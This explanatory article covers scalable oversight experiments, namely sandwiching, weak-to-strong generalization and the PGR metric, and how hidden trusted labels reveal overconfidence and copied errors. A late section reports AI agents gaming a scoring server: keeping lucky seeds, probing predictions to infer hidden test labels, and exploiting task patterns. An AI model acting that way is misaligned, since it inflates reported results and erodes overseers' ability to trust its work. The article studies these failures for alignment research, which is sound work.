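# Held-out trusted labels in sandwiching and weak-to-strong experiments, and what could replace them beyond human competence

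## What are held-out trusted labels, and why must the supervisor not see them?

Developers rely largely on human judgment to steer language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method, people compare a model's answers and training reinforces the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. AI safety researchers expect this to fail as models take on problems their raters do not understand. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that would still work then. An oversight method is any procedure meant to let a weaker supervisor judge or train a stronger model.

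*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human rater can reliably say whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. A rater who cannot tell safe code from dangerous code also cannot tell whether a new training method has made the model's code safer.

Suppose a supervisor gets 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions right and grades two models against its own answers. One model copies the supervisor on every question, and the other answers every question correctly. The copier scores 100%, because it agrees with the supervisor even on the 40% of questions the supervisor gets wrong. The correct model scores 60%, because it agrees with the supervisor only when the supervisor is right. The supervisor will prefer the copier, and more diligence will not help,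 since the supervisor is already giving its best answer to each question.

Experimenters get around this by working on tasks where somebody else knows the answer. A trusted label is an answer that the experimenter accepts as correct and uses to score others; papers also call it a gold label or ground truth. It may come from an expert or from the answer key of an existing test. The label is held-out when the experimenter uses it only for scoring and keeps it from the supervisor and out of the stronger model's training. Such labels are used both in sandwiching, where the supervisors are human, and in the weak-to-strong experiment, where the supervisor is a small model.

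### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra made the proposal in her 2021 post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She used the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained on a vast amount of text about illness. It could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on the internet, but by default it imitated those strangers. Cotra asked how people who knew less about medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had.

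She deliberately excluded games such as Go, where a program already played better than any human, because the rules determine who won and that signal is enough to train on. She wanted what she called fuzzy tasks, such as giving advice or summarising research, for which nobody can write a simple program that supplies the training signal.

Her recipe is to find a model whose ability lies between that of two groups of people, then help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. In her coding example, expert software engineers first fine-tune a model (train an existing model further on a particular task) to write short functions, using their own demonstrations and feedback. People who cannot code then try to reach the same performance by some other process. In her translation example, people fluent in both English and French train a model, and people who know one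 of the languages and have at most a dictionary for the other try to match its performance. The expert-trained model is the reference point.

One reader of the post worried that the problem would be too easy, because anyone who wants expert medical advice from GPT-3 can fine-tune it on a corpus of expert medical advice. Another argued that the exercise is interesting only if the experts are "completely and totally absent from the training process" and none of their data is used in it. Cotra agreed and wrote that she should have stressed this more.

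A sceptical commenter compared the sandwiching problem to drafting a contract. A business owner knows what he wants but little law, while his lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. The expert corresponds to an owner who also knows contract law, and the commenter expected that owner to end up with a much better contract, as such owners usually have for centuries. Cotra agreed that the sandwiching problem might be hard to solve without conceptual progress, but thought that attempting it could produce some of that progress. The comparison also shows why the expert is needed, since the ordinary owner may never learn what his contract left out unless someone compares it with the expert's.

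Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, a paper mainly from the AI company Anthropic, turned the proposal into an experimental design with three parties:

- The expert evaluators have all the skill the task requires and judge in good faith. They serve only as a reference for evaluating the other two parties.
- The model has most or all of the necessary skill, but does significantly worse than the experts when someone uses it in a straightforward way.
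- The non-expert participants understand the task and mean well, but lack some crucial knowledge, so that unaided they can neither do the task reliably nor oversee a model that does it.

Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if some modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on a moderate amount of good data, makes it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable of the task but still does it poorly when simply asked. The non-experts try to close the gap between what the model could do and what it does.

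The work then runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try repeatedly to get the model to perform well, and they stop when they are convinced that it does. The experts then compare the result with the behaviour of a model aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight strategy and rerun the inner loop until they can say whether any strategy of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often it fails and how harmful the failures are likely to be. Because the experts judge the result only after the non-experts have stopped, the experiment can catch people who are convinced and wrong. Bowman and colleagues want a technique that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, without correction from the outer loop, because a future overseer of a model that outperforms every expert will get no correction.

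Their own first experiment relaxed the design in two ways. Participants could only talk with the model, not retrain it, and the researchers scored them against existing answer keys to multiple-choice questions instead of using experts. Using answer keys is cheap and common, but the paper acknowledges that they don't show how well the model could have done in an expert's hands.

Trusted labels also helped Bowman and colleagues identify two participants who probably had knowledge that non-experts should lack, which would have been hard to do without the labels. Ten people took part, five on questions from MMLU (a collection of exam questions, many of them specialised) and five on QuALITY (questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with five minutes allowed, too little to read the story). In each group, one person scored far above the other four when working without the model (84% against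 57% on MMLU, 89% against 49% on QuALITY). Both also beat the model's best result, so the researchers left them out of the analysis.

The inner loop can use any oversight method. The best known is debate, in which two models, or one model playing both sides, argue against each other before a weaker judge, who then picks an answer. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, a baseline in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. In both methods, a model assigned a wrong answer is under pressure to make it look right. Bowman and colleagues consider this a reason to study debate with sandwiching, because it makes even a normally helpful model behave like a capable and misleading one. The experimenter measures how often the judge's answer matches the trusted label, which is hidden from the judge because a judge who had seen it could choose the correct answer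 without considering the arguments.

Later experiments with the protocol vary in what they hide and from whom. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) has non-experts steer a model towards a professional requirements document for a website, then compares the document with the intended one. In most runs the non-expert is a language model that receives the intended requirements in its instructions, and another language model does most of the scoring. Here the supervisor knows the target but has trouble spelling it out, so the model writing the document has to draw it out through questions. This difficulty is real in software work, but studying it tells us less about a supervisor who does not know the right answer.

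### The weak-to-strong experiment

Experiments with people are slow. Burns and colleagues replaced the weak human with a weak model, which lets researchers run the experiment with any pair of models on any task that has a dataset and a performance measure. They used models of many sizes from the GPT-4 family. For language tasks, they turned 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment into yes-or-no questions, then proceeded as follows.

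1. They split the training examples in half, keeping related examples (those that share a question, for instance) in the same half. A separate test set stayed outside both halves.
2. They trained a small model on the trusted labels of one half. This is the supervisor.
3. The supervisor answered the questions in the other half. Its answers, recorded as probabilities, became the weak labels.
4. They trained a large model on the weak labels. This is the student.
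5. They trained the same large model on trusted labels instead. Its score is the ceiling, which Burns and colleagues describe as corresponding, intuitively, to "everything the strong model knows".
6. They scored the models on the test set, against its trusted labels.

The split in the first step matters because a supervisor that labelled its own training examples could reproduce memorised trusted labels, and the student would then receive far better supervision than the supervisor can give on new examples. The chess version of the experiment likewise uses 50,000 puzzles for the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for the test.

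It is not obvious that the student should ever do better than its supervisor, since it trains on the supervisor's answers, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues reason that a large model has already picked up much of the relevant knowledge in its earlier training, so the weak labels need only point it towards the task. The opposite possibility is that the student learns to predict what the supervisor would say. Where student and supervisor disagree, someone has to decide whether the student has corrected a mistake or made a new one, and only the trusted label can settle that. (In nearly every setting they tried, the students did outscore their supervisors, by widely varying margins.)

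### Three jobs for trusted labels

Trusted labels appear in this procedure in three places, and it is easy to run them together.

Burns and colleagues use some trusted labels to train the supervisor, which is a quick way to make a weak judge with realistic errors. Other supervisors would also work. In one side experiment they used an old image classifier, AlexNet, off the shelf, and they suggest that future work could use labels from third graders.

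They also set the ceiling. Without it, a student's score of 72% would be hard to interpret, because nobody would know whether the model could have reached 75% or 95%.

The trusted labels also score the student, and this is the only job for which they must stay hidden from the method under test. The labels used to train the supervisor and set the ceiling don't need to be hidden, provided that the student trains only on the supervisor's guesses. But if the supervisor, the student or some rule inside the method uses the test labels, the score no longer measures what the method can do without them. For example, Burns and colleagues report that stopping the student's training when its test accuracy peaks raises the score, but they don't count this as a valid method because finding the peak requires knowing the answers.

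### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues combine the three scores into one number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has gained 12 points out of a possible 20, so PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A student that matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that matches the ceiling gets 1. PGR is negative when the student scores below its supervisor and above 1 when it beats the ceiling.

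PGR is useful because it puts very different tasks on one scale, but it doesn't show which errors remain. Suppose a supervisor gets 600 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right. One student keeps all 600 and corrects 120 of the supervisor's 400 mistakes. Another corrects 220 of the mistakes but gets 100 questions wrong that the supervisor had right. Both score 72%, so both have a PGR of 0.6. But the first student copied all 280 of its errors from the supervisor, while the second copied 180 and made 100 of its own. The first agrees with the supervisor on 88% of questions and the second on 68%. Burns and colleagues measure this agreement separately, and split it by whether the supervisor was right or wrong. For students trained in the plain way, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. A student that was always right would agree with the supervisor exactly as often as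 the supervisor was right, so the excess is a sign of copied mistakes.

Someone who wants to use the student as a safety classifier would care about this difference. Randomly scattered errors are a nuisance, but the human supervisors will never notice errors that repeat their own blind spots.

PGR also becomes unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, one extra point of student accuracy raises PGR by 0.05. If the supervisor scores 78% instead, one extra point raises it by 0.5. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a measured accuracy near 80% by about 1.3 points either way. That shifts PGR by about 0.07 in the first case and 0.65 in the second, and a shift of 0.65 can make a useless method look nearly perfect or a nearly perfect one look useless.

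A higher PGR does not mean a better student, either, because strong models have different ceilings. In the image experiment, AlexNet scored 56.6%. A student with a ceiling of 63.7% reached 60.7%, a PGR of 57.8%. Another student, built on a stronger model with a ceiling of 74.9%, reached 64.2%, a PGR of only 41.5%. The second student is the better choice for producing accurate labels. PGR is more useful for measuring how much ability weak supervision leaves untapped, and by that measure the second case is more worrying.

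Finally, PGR is misleading if the ceiling is out of date. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues gave the student additional training on unlabeled text from the task, and its score rose. This training also improved models that learned from trusted labels, so they gave it to the ceiling model too before computing PGR. Keeping the old ceiling would have credited the method with an improvement that had nothing to do with weak supervision. For example, with a supervisor at 60% and a student at 76%, PGR is 0.8 with an outdated ceiling of 80% and 0.67 with an updated ceiling of 84%.

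### Why hide the labels at all?

If the supervisor in a weak-to-strong experiment could look up the trusted labels for the questions it has to answer, its weak labels would be the trusted labels. The student would then get the same training as the ceiling and match its performance, whatever method the researchers were testing. The experiment would be ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from correct answers, and that is already known to work when correct answers are available. The supervisor does see trusted labels for its own half of the data, but this does no harm because it uses its own judgment to label other questions for the student.

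The same holds for people. In sandwiching, the ban on expert help extends to existing written material, so in Cotra's medical example the non-clinicians may not consult the medical literature. The experiment stands in for a situation in which there are no experts, and a textbook contains experts' judgments on problems they have already solved. The ban therefore applies even though any sensible person overseeing a medical chatbot would open a textbook. Cotra also asked that the researchers' procedure not rely on their own understanding of the subject in a way that would not carry over to other subjects. This is hard to enforce, and researchers who revise their method after reading the scores bring in some of the hidden information.

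Held-out labels therefore require that correct answers exist and that the people whose oversight is being tested don't see them. This is possible as long as someone is competent at the task. In an appendix to her post, Cotra asked what happens when a model becomes better than all humans at some fuzzy task, such as picking stocks, and no reference model trained on correct answers exists. She was unsure, but guessed that techniques that had worked in several domains, and for people at several skill levels, would have a good chance of still working just past the level of the best humans. Experiments with trusted labels can make that guess more or less plausible, but they can't test it beyond that level.

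A task is uncheckable if no available person or program can determine whether an answer is right. A human can still supervise such a task and a student can still train on it, but nobody can compute the ceiling, the supervisor's score or the student's score, so PGR can't be computed either. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote to the step in which they train the ceiling. For tasks that superhuman models solve and humans cannot evaluate, they write, "we will not have access to ground truth labels". They used the labels in their own experiments "for scientific and evaluation purposes".

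## What did hidden labels reveal that the supervisors could not see?

After each supervisor questioned a model, Bowman and colleagues recorded the supervisor's answer and confidence in it, then compared both with the answer key.

After the researchers dropped the two outliers, eight people remained, four on each task. They questioned a 2022 chat model with 52 billion parameters that was trained to be helpful. Participants could type anything into the chat and could reset the conversation, which wiped the model's memory of its earlier claims. They then chose one of four options and marked their confidence from 25% (a blind guess) to 100%. Each person answered 100 questions this way, then another 100 without the model.

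| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People questioning the model | 75% | 77% |
| The same people, votes pooled | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

In the best prompting setup, the model reasoned through each question 20 times, and the researchers kept the attempt that a separate model of human preferences scored highest. On MMLU they also gave the model five solved examples. The expert figure for MMLU is only the benchmark makers' guess at what a committee of specialists would score.

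Together, people and model beat either one alone. Average confidence also rose, from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. These averages are close to the participants' actual accuracy, but the answers people were surest of were wrong more often than their confidence implied. The pooled votes reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions and 89 of the 100 QuALITY questions. At that level, about one answer in each group should be wrong, but the answer key showed about 16 and 11 errors. These were roughly three quarters of all the mistakes in the pooled answers (22 on MMLU and 14 on QuALITY), so a supervisor who rechecked only the doubtful answers would have missed most of them.

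In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible, because they knew too little to check them. Participants saw the correct answer after each question so that they could learn which ways of questioning worked, which made the task easier than real oversight in one respect. Even with this feedback, their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, and they remained overconfident.

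### Did the questioning help?

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found a simpler explanation for the table's MMLU result than people cross-examining the model into telling the truth. Participants could have answered a question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise taken the model's word for it. This fits the finding that participants were significantly less likely to be right on a question when they exchanged more than one message with the model. That finding doesn't prove that talking hurt, because harder questions may lead to longer chats.

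A rough calculation shows how much this rule could raise scores. Suppose a person knows 43% of the MMLU answers and guesses among the four options on the rest. Alone, that person scores about 57%, as the participants did. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions too, the pair scores about 43 + 33 = 76%. Bowman and colleagues measured 75%. The estimate is probably too high, because a model probably does worse on questions that people find hard. Still, the pair can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never catches a model's mistake. This works only while people know things that the model does not, and Recchia and colleagues expect that advantage to shrink as models improve.

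The rule explains QuALITY less well, because participants asked the model for quotations and checked them against the story.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment on topics most people know little about. They gave 192 people recruited online four two-option questions each, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on Lojban, an invented language. They chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four, and told participants that it was right most of the time. People scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. Copying the model's direct answers would have given them 75%.

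Without the answer key, the sessions would have looked like a success. People typically spent about seven minutes on a question, and the probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. Checking against the key showed that they moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the chat. This group did better on the questions the model got wrong, but its overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73% against 69%).

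In 72 of the transcripts, the participant reached the right answer although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions in what the model said, pieced together the answer from several lines of questioning, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

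More time and internet access seemed to do little to make up for a lack of expertise. In a second study, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each, spending about 20 minutes researching each of GPT-4's answers online. Half also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. They scored 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing the research, even when those answers were wrong.

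People can still add something when the task suits them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had raters judge whether sentences were factually accurate. On the cases where the model was least sure, unaided raters scored 69.3% and the model 60%. The researchers tried several kinds of AI help and split the results by whether the assistant's verdict was correct. Raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were about 85% accurate on the cases it had judged correctly, so they rejected some good advice. Raters who saw a debate did no better or worse than unaided raters, whether the assistant was right or wrong, and may have ignored it. Without trusted labels, a designer could measure how often raters follow the assistant, but not whether they should follow it more or less.

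Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested the same hope on a wider range of material, with 1,886 questions covering specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception detection. More than 420 lay raters took part. On the questions in the main comparison, the raters' majority votes were right 49.9% of the time and GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues then built rules that chose between the two answers based on how confident the people and the model were. The best rules scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the model alone, which the study was far too small to distinguish from chance.

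Part of the reason is that people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule could gain no more than that. The other part is that the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception questions, where a safety team would most want to know when to call in a human, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

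Xu and colleagues also showed raters the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model was unsure. The raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. According to the answer key, raters gained 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly, so the help mostly led them to agree with correct answers. The raters were not specialists, and experts might well do better, especially on the science questions.

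### Students that copy their supervisors' mistakes

The weak-to-strong experiment removes the human and so avoids the problem of misplaced confidence, but it has its own blind spot. Burns and colleagues began with the simplest method, which they call naive finetuning. They trained the large model on the small model's labels without any other help.

Students did surprisingly well on the 22 language tasks. They recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even when the supervisor was tiny by comparison, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. The third test was reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of several replies a person would prefer. Developers use these predictions as the training signal in RLHF. Burns and colleagues used the comparison data behind ChatGPT's reward models and found that students usually recovered only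 about 10% of the gap. Students almost never recovered more than 20%, even when they were not much larger than the supervisor.

The reward modelling figure matters more for safety because this task is the closest of the three to how developers train assistants. Burns and colleagues conclude from it that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They list why the two results differ as an open question. They also warn that the students had probably seen material like many of the language tasks in earlier training, which may have inflated those results.

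An experimenter with no trusted labels could not have computed either percentage. They could still have measured how well the student matched the supervisor's labels, but that measure can improve while the student gets worse.

In an invented example, a supervisor gets 600 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right. Partway through training, the student agrees with 540 of the 600 correct answers and copies 220 of the 400 mistakes, so it matches the supervisor on 76% of questions and is right on 72%. By the end, it agrees with 580 of the correct answers and copies 300 of the mistakes, so it matches the supervisor on 88% of questions but is right on only 68%. The supervisor can see only that agreement has risen, so training seems to have gone well.

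Burns and colleagues saw this pattern in their real students. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on trusted labels often rose and then fell, and the fall began before the student had gone through the training data once. The student was learning the kinds of mistake its supervisor makes, which it could then repeat on new questions. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises particular examples after seeing them repeatedly, because the student had not yet seen any example twice.

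PGR at the end of training was typically about 5 points below its peak in reward modelling and about 15 points below on the language tasks. Stopping training when the student best matched the supervisor's labels recovered only about 5 of those 15 points, so agreement with the supervisor was a poor guide to when the student performed best. In principle, more data makes the problem worse, because a student that perfectly fitted an unlimited supply of weak labels would copy its supervisor and have a PGR of zero.

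Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, an encouraging surprise given that they had more capacity to learn them. A modified training method that encourages the student to trust its own confident answers reduced the copying further. But this pattern may be an accident of using models as supervisors, since nobody had trained the students to predict what small language models say. Future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so Burns and colleagues think human errors may be much easier for them to imitate.

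These 2023 experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. Burns and colleagues gave supervisor and student the same kind of data, and the student almost always outperformed the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that when the supervisor has learned from data that differ substantially from the student's, weak supervision helps much less, and the student sometimes ends up worse than its supervisor. A human overseer facing an unfamiliar kind of problem is in a similar position, and without trusted labels would not know that the student had fallen behind.

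The paper's remedy is to train the student on several weak supervisors and let it learn how much weight to give each. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, without being told which one that was. This is promising, although it took trusted labels to establish which supervisor was best.

### Requirements that users could not spell out

The website study by Zhou and colleagues is useful because it scores documents piece by piece, and a long document, unlike a multiple-choice answer, can be partly right. The researchers collected information about real websites and had a language model write a requirements document for each, which they treated as what the user secretly wanted. The user began with a short request, such as wanting a site for sharing recipes. The alignment score is the share of the intended document's separate requirements that the finished document meets.

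Their method breaks the job into a tree of small decisions. At each step the user picks or ranks options, or replies that they don't care or don't know, and the replies determine the next question. The researchers compared this with free-form conversation and with coding tools that wrote the document directly from the request. They ran 37 test cases, with a language model playing the user.

| Model writing the document | No conversation | Free conversation | Tree of choices |
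|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

For two of the three models, free conversation produced a worse document than no conversation. Anyone who had answered a series of questions would expect the opposite, and would have nothing to compare the result with. Even at the best score, 0.67, the document missed a third of what the user wanted after a long and apparently thorough interview.

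The headline gain of 54% compares the tree with free conversation for Gemini, the pairing with the weakest baseline. Gemini's gain over no conversation is 19%. The overall scores are also hard to reconcile with the paper's scores for the five parts of the document. If each part counts equally, Gemini's gain over free conversation is about 31%. The tree still comes out ahead for all three models with either set of scores.

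A larger doubt concerns the expert, which in the main experiment is a language model checking a list of requirements that another language model wrote. Zhou and colleagues report that three models agreed with one another on 87% to 90% of judgments, and that hired annotators found only 0.5% of the listed requirements unreasonable. Neither result establishes that a software professional would score the documents the same way. Human judges scored some of the finished websites, but only ones that had deployed successfully. They gave the baseline sites 0.45 on average, compared with 0.34 from the model judge. The paper reports that they also found the new method's sites better aligned. The test with a real user involved one hired non-expert and ten cases, and scores rose over the interaction.

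Zhou and colleagues also trained the interviewing model on the users' reactions alone, penalising it whenever a user replied that they didn't care. They trained on two parts of the document and tested on all five. Scores rose on the two trained parts, from 0.61 to 0.63 and from 0.55 to 0.59. Of the other three scores, one rose slightly and two fell, from 0.54 to 0.52 and from 0.52 to 0.50. When GPT-5 took over the other jobs in the system, all five parts improved a little. Changes this small may be noise. But a developer with only the users' replies would have seen fewer and fewer users say they didn't care, and would have had no reason to suspect that any part of the document was getting worse.

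## How do hidden labels influence the method anyway?

In every experiment so far, the researchers saw scores computed from the trusted labels. A researcher who tries ten ways of training a student and publishes the one that scored best has used the trusted labels to make that choice, even if the supervisor and the student never saw them. The published score will tend to be too high, because the chosen method probably did best partly by luck on those particular test questions.

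Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they scored students against trusted labels "many times while iterating on methods". Besides the training method that encourages students to trust their own confident answers, they tried ten other approaches, such as keeping only the weak labels that the supervisor was most confident in. Most of these improved little or not at all on naive finetuning, and the researchers knew this only from those scores.

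The method they kept has settings that someone had to choose, such as how much weight training gives to the student's own answers (0.5 for most students, 0.75 for the largest). It also assumes that half the answers are "yes". In each training batch, it treats the half that the student rates most likely to be "yes" as confident yes answers and the rest as no answers. Half is the correct share because Burns and colleagues had balanced the datasets. They note that on unbalanced data the share should come from the supervisor's labels. Splitting batches this way made little difference on most tasks but helped significantly on a few, so on those tasks the students benefited from the experimenters' knowledge of the share of yes answers.

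Burns and colleagues limited the influence of hidden labels by keeping their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks out of development. They adjusted settings only on smaller models and on 8 of the 22 datasets. With the smallest supervisor and GPT-4 as the student, the confidence method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Tuning to the student can't easily explain this gain, because they had not tuned on GPT-4. The median includes the 8 datasets they tuned on, but the paper plots each dataset separately and identifies those 8, so readers can compare them with the rest.

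### Stopping at the right moment

Researchers can also use trusted labels to choose how long to train. Burns and colleagues call it "cheating" to stop training at the student's peak accuracy. Doing so recovers the PGR that the student would otherwise lose by the end of training (about 5 points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks). They warn that these figures may be slightly too high, because the highest point on a noisy curve is partly luck.

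The effect is large enough to change a paper's conclusions. In reward modelling, naive finetuning recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues combined this kind of stopping with extra training on unlabeled text and recovered 30% to 40%, which is comparable with their results on language tasks and chess. A reader who didn't know that hidden labels were used to choose the stopping point could conclude that weak supervision works about as well for reward modelling as for the other two.

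On an uncheckable task there is no accuracy curve, so the researcher can't see when accuracy peaks and stop training there. They could take a stopping rule from a checkable task instead, for example "stop after 40% of the data". But in Burns and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell early for students much larger than their supervisors and typically kept rising for slightly larger ones. A rule that suits one pair of models can therefore be wrong for another, and the researcher would have the least evidence for choosing a rule when the gap between student and supervisor is wider than any yet studied.

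### Nine agents and a scoring server

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better ways to train a strong student model on a weak supervisor's labels. These AI agents tried out methods much faster than people can. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion.

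The researchers built three yes-or-no tasks: judging which of two chat replies people prefer, whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and whether a piece of code is correct. Each task had one test set that resembled the training data and another that differed from it, for instance with harder problems. The agents did their main search on the chat task. Each could propose ideas, train models and analyse results in its own isolated environment, and all nine shared findings and code. The researchers removed all trusted labels, for both training and test questions, from these environments. An agent tested an idea by sending its student's predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. Agents could submit as often as they liked.

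Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

One of their best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, uses no trusted labels in training. It gives more weight to weak labels that agree with a signal found inside the student, then adjusts the student until its answers are confident and stay the same when the two chat replies swap places. Someone could follow every step on a task whose answers can't be checked. But the recipe also specifies 16 random starts, a particular rule for discarding outlying answers and many other details, and the agents had scores from the server to guide them while they developed it.

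Some agents used the server more directly. In an extreme case, an agent trained students with many random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. It kept the student with the best score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Suppose 20 students all have a true accuracy of 72%, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about one point. The best of the 20 will typically score about 73.9%. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 80%, selecting that student raises the measured PGR from 0.6 to 0.69, although no student has improved.

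Agents also worked out test labels from the scores. On a yes-or-no task, an agent can change one prediction, leave the others alone and see whether PGR goes up or down. If the test has 1,000 questions and the gap is 20 points, one answer moves PGR by 0.005, which is small but detectable. Wen and colleagues saw agents recover the labels of the five test questions they were least sure of. Five labels would hardly affect the result in this example, but an agent that did the same for every question would have all the test labels.

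On the coding task, agents checked the code by writing tests and running it, without using either the weak supervisor or the student's knowledge. They produced trusted labels of their own this way, so no hidden label leaked, but the task was meant to stand in for problems where nobody can produce such labels. Other agents exploited patterns in the questions. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On the coding task, agents grouped the solutions by which model had written them and found which groups were more often right.

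None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic writes in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), its summary of the study, that it detected and disqualified such entries. That is fairly easy when an agent runs the code it is supposed to judge, but much harder with lucky seeds, because any search keeps whatever scored best and there is no clear point at which this becomes cheating.

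Wen and colleagues write that, with unlimited submissions, "essentially our test set is a validation set". Researchers use a validation set to choose between models during development, and a test set to measure the final choice once. A validation score is biased upwards because the researchers picked the model that did well on that set. The 0.97 is biased in the same way. Wen and colleagues also write that the agents' ideas generalise well to the held-out chat data, but the server had been using those data to score the ideas all along. Separate tests give better evidence that the agents found something real. In those tests, the agents' best method also beat the human-tuned baselines on maths and coding, though it brought no significant gain on a production model.

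### How quickly a reused test set wears out

If a researcher fixes a number of students in advance and scores them all on the same test, the best score will be somewhat too high. The error scales roughly as √(log k / n), where k is the number of students and n is the number of test questions, so it grows very slowly as students are added. If the researcher instead looks at each score before deciding what to try next, which statisticians call adaptive reuse, the error can grow as fast as √(k / n).

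*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how hidden labels can influence a method through an attack on the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions. The attacker submits random guesses to a yes-or-no test and keeps the submissions that score at least 50%. The final entry answers each question by a majority vote of the kept submissions. On average, these do very slightly better than chance on these particular questions, and the vote combines their advantages. The table gives approximate expected scores, calculated from probability. On new questions, every entry would have an expected score of 50%.

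| Random submissions | Best single guess, 4,000 questions | Majority vote, 4,000 questions | Majority vote, 16,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% | 51.8% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% | 53.6% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 63.9% | 57.1% |

Picking the best single guess gains less than 3 points even after 1,600 submissions. The vote gains 7 points after 400 submissions, and its bias roughly doubles each time the number of submissions quadruples. A test set four times as large halves the bias. In an experiment where the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, a bias of 7 points would add 0.35 to PGR.

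An analyst can make this mistake even while trying to be careful. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 measurements of each example. The measurements are all random noise and the labels are coin flips, so no rule can beat 50% accuracy. The analyst keeps only the measurements that show the same correlation with the label in the training and held-out data, combines the 500 strongest into a rule, and tests it on the held-out data. The measured accuracy is more than 63%, because she had already used the same data to choose the measurements.

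Under plain scoring, the test set must grow in proportion to the number of submissions to keep this worst-case bias constant. An earlier paper from the same group, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), gives an efficient procedure for which the test set needs to grow only with the square root of the number of questions the analyst asks. No efficient procedure can do much better if the analyst may ask anything.

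Ordinary research seems to overfit to hidden labels much less than the worst case allows. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a real contest hosted by the company Kaggle, with 1,785 valid submissions and 3,600 questions behind the public leaderboard. Chance could generally explain the differences between public scores and those on a separate private set. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, suggest that this is because successful machine learning methods are simple to describe. They had Claude agents develop models on a validation set, then compressed each method into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Fresh agents with the prompt and the training data, but no access to the validation set, largely reproduced the original performance. Such a short prompt can hold little information about particular validation questions.

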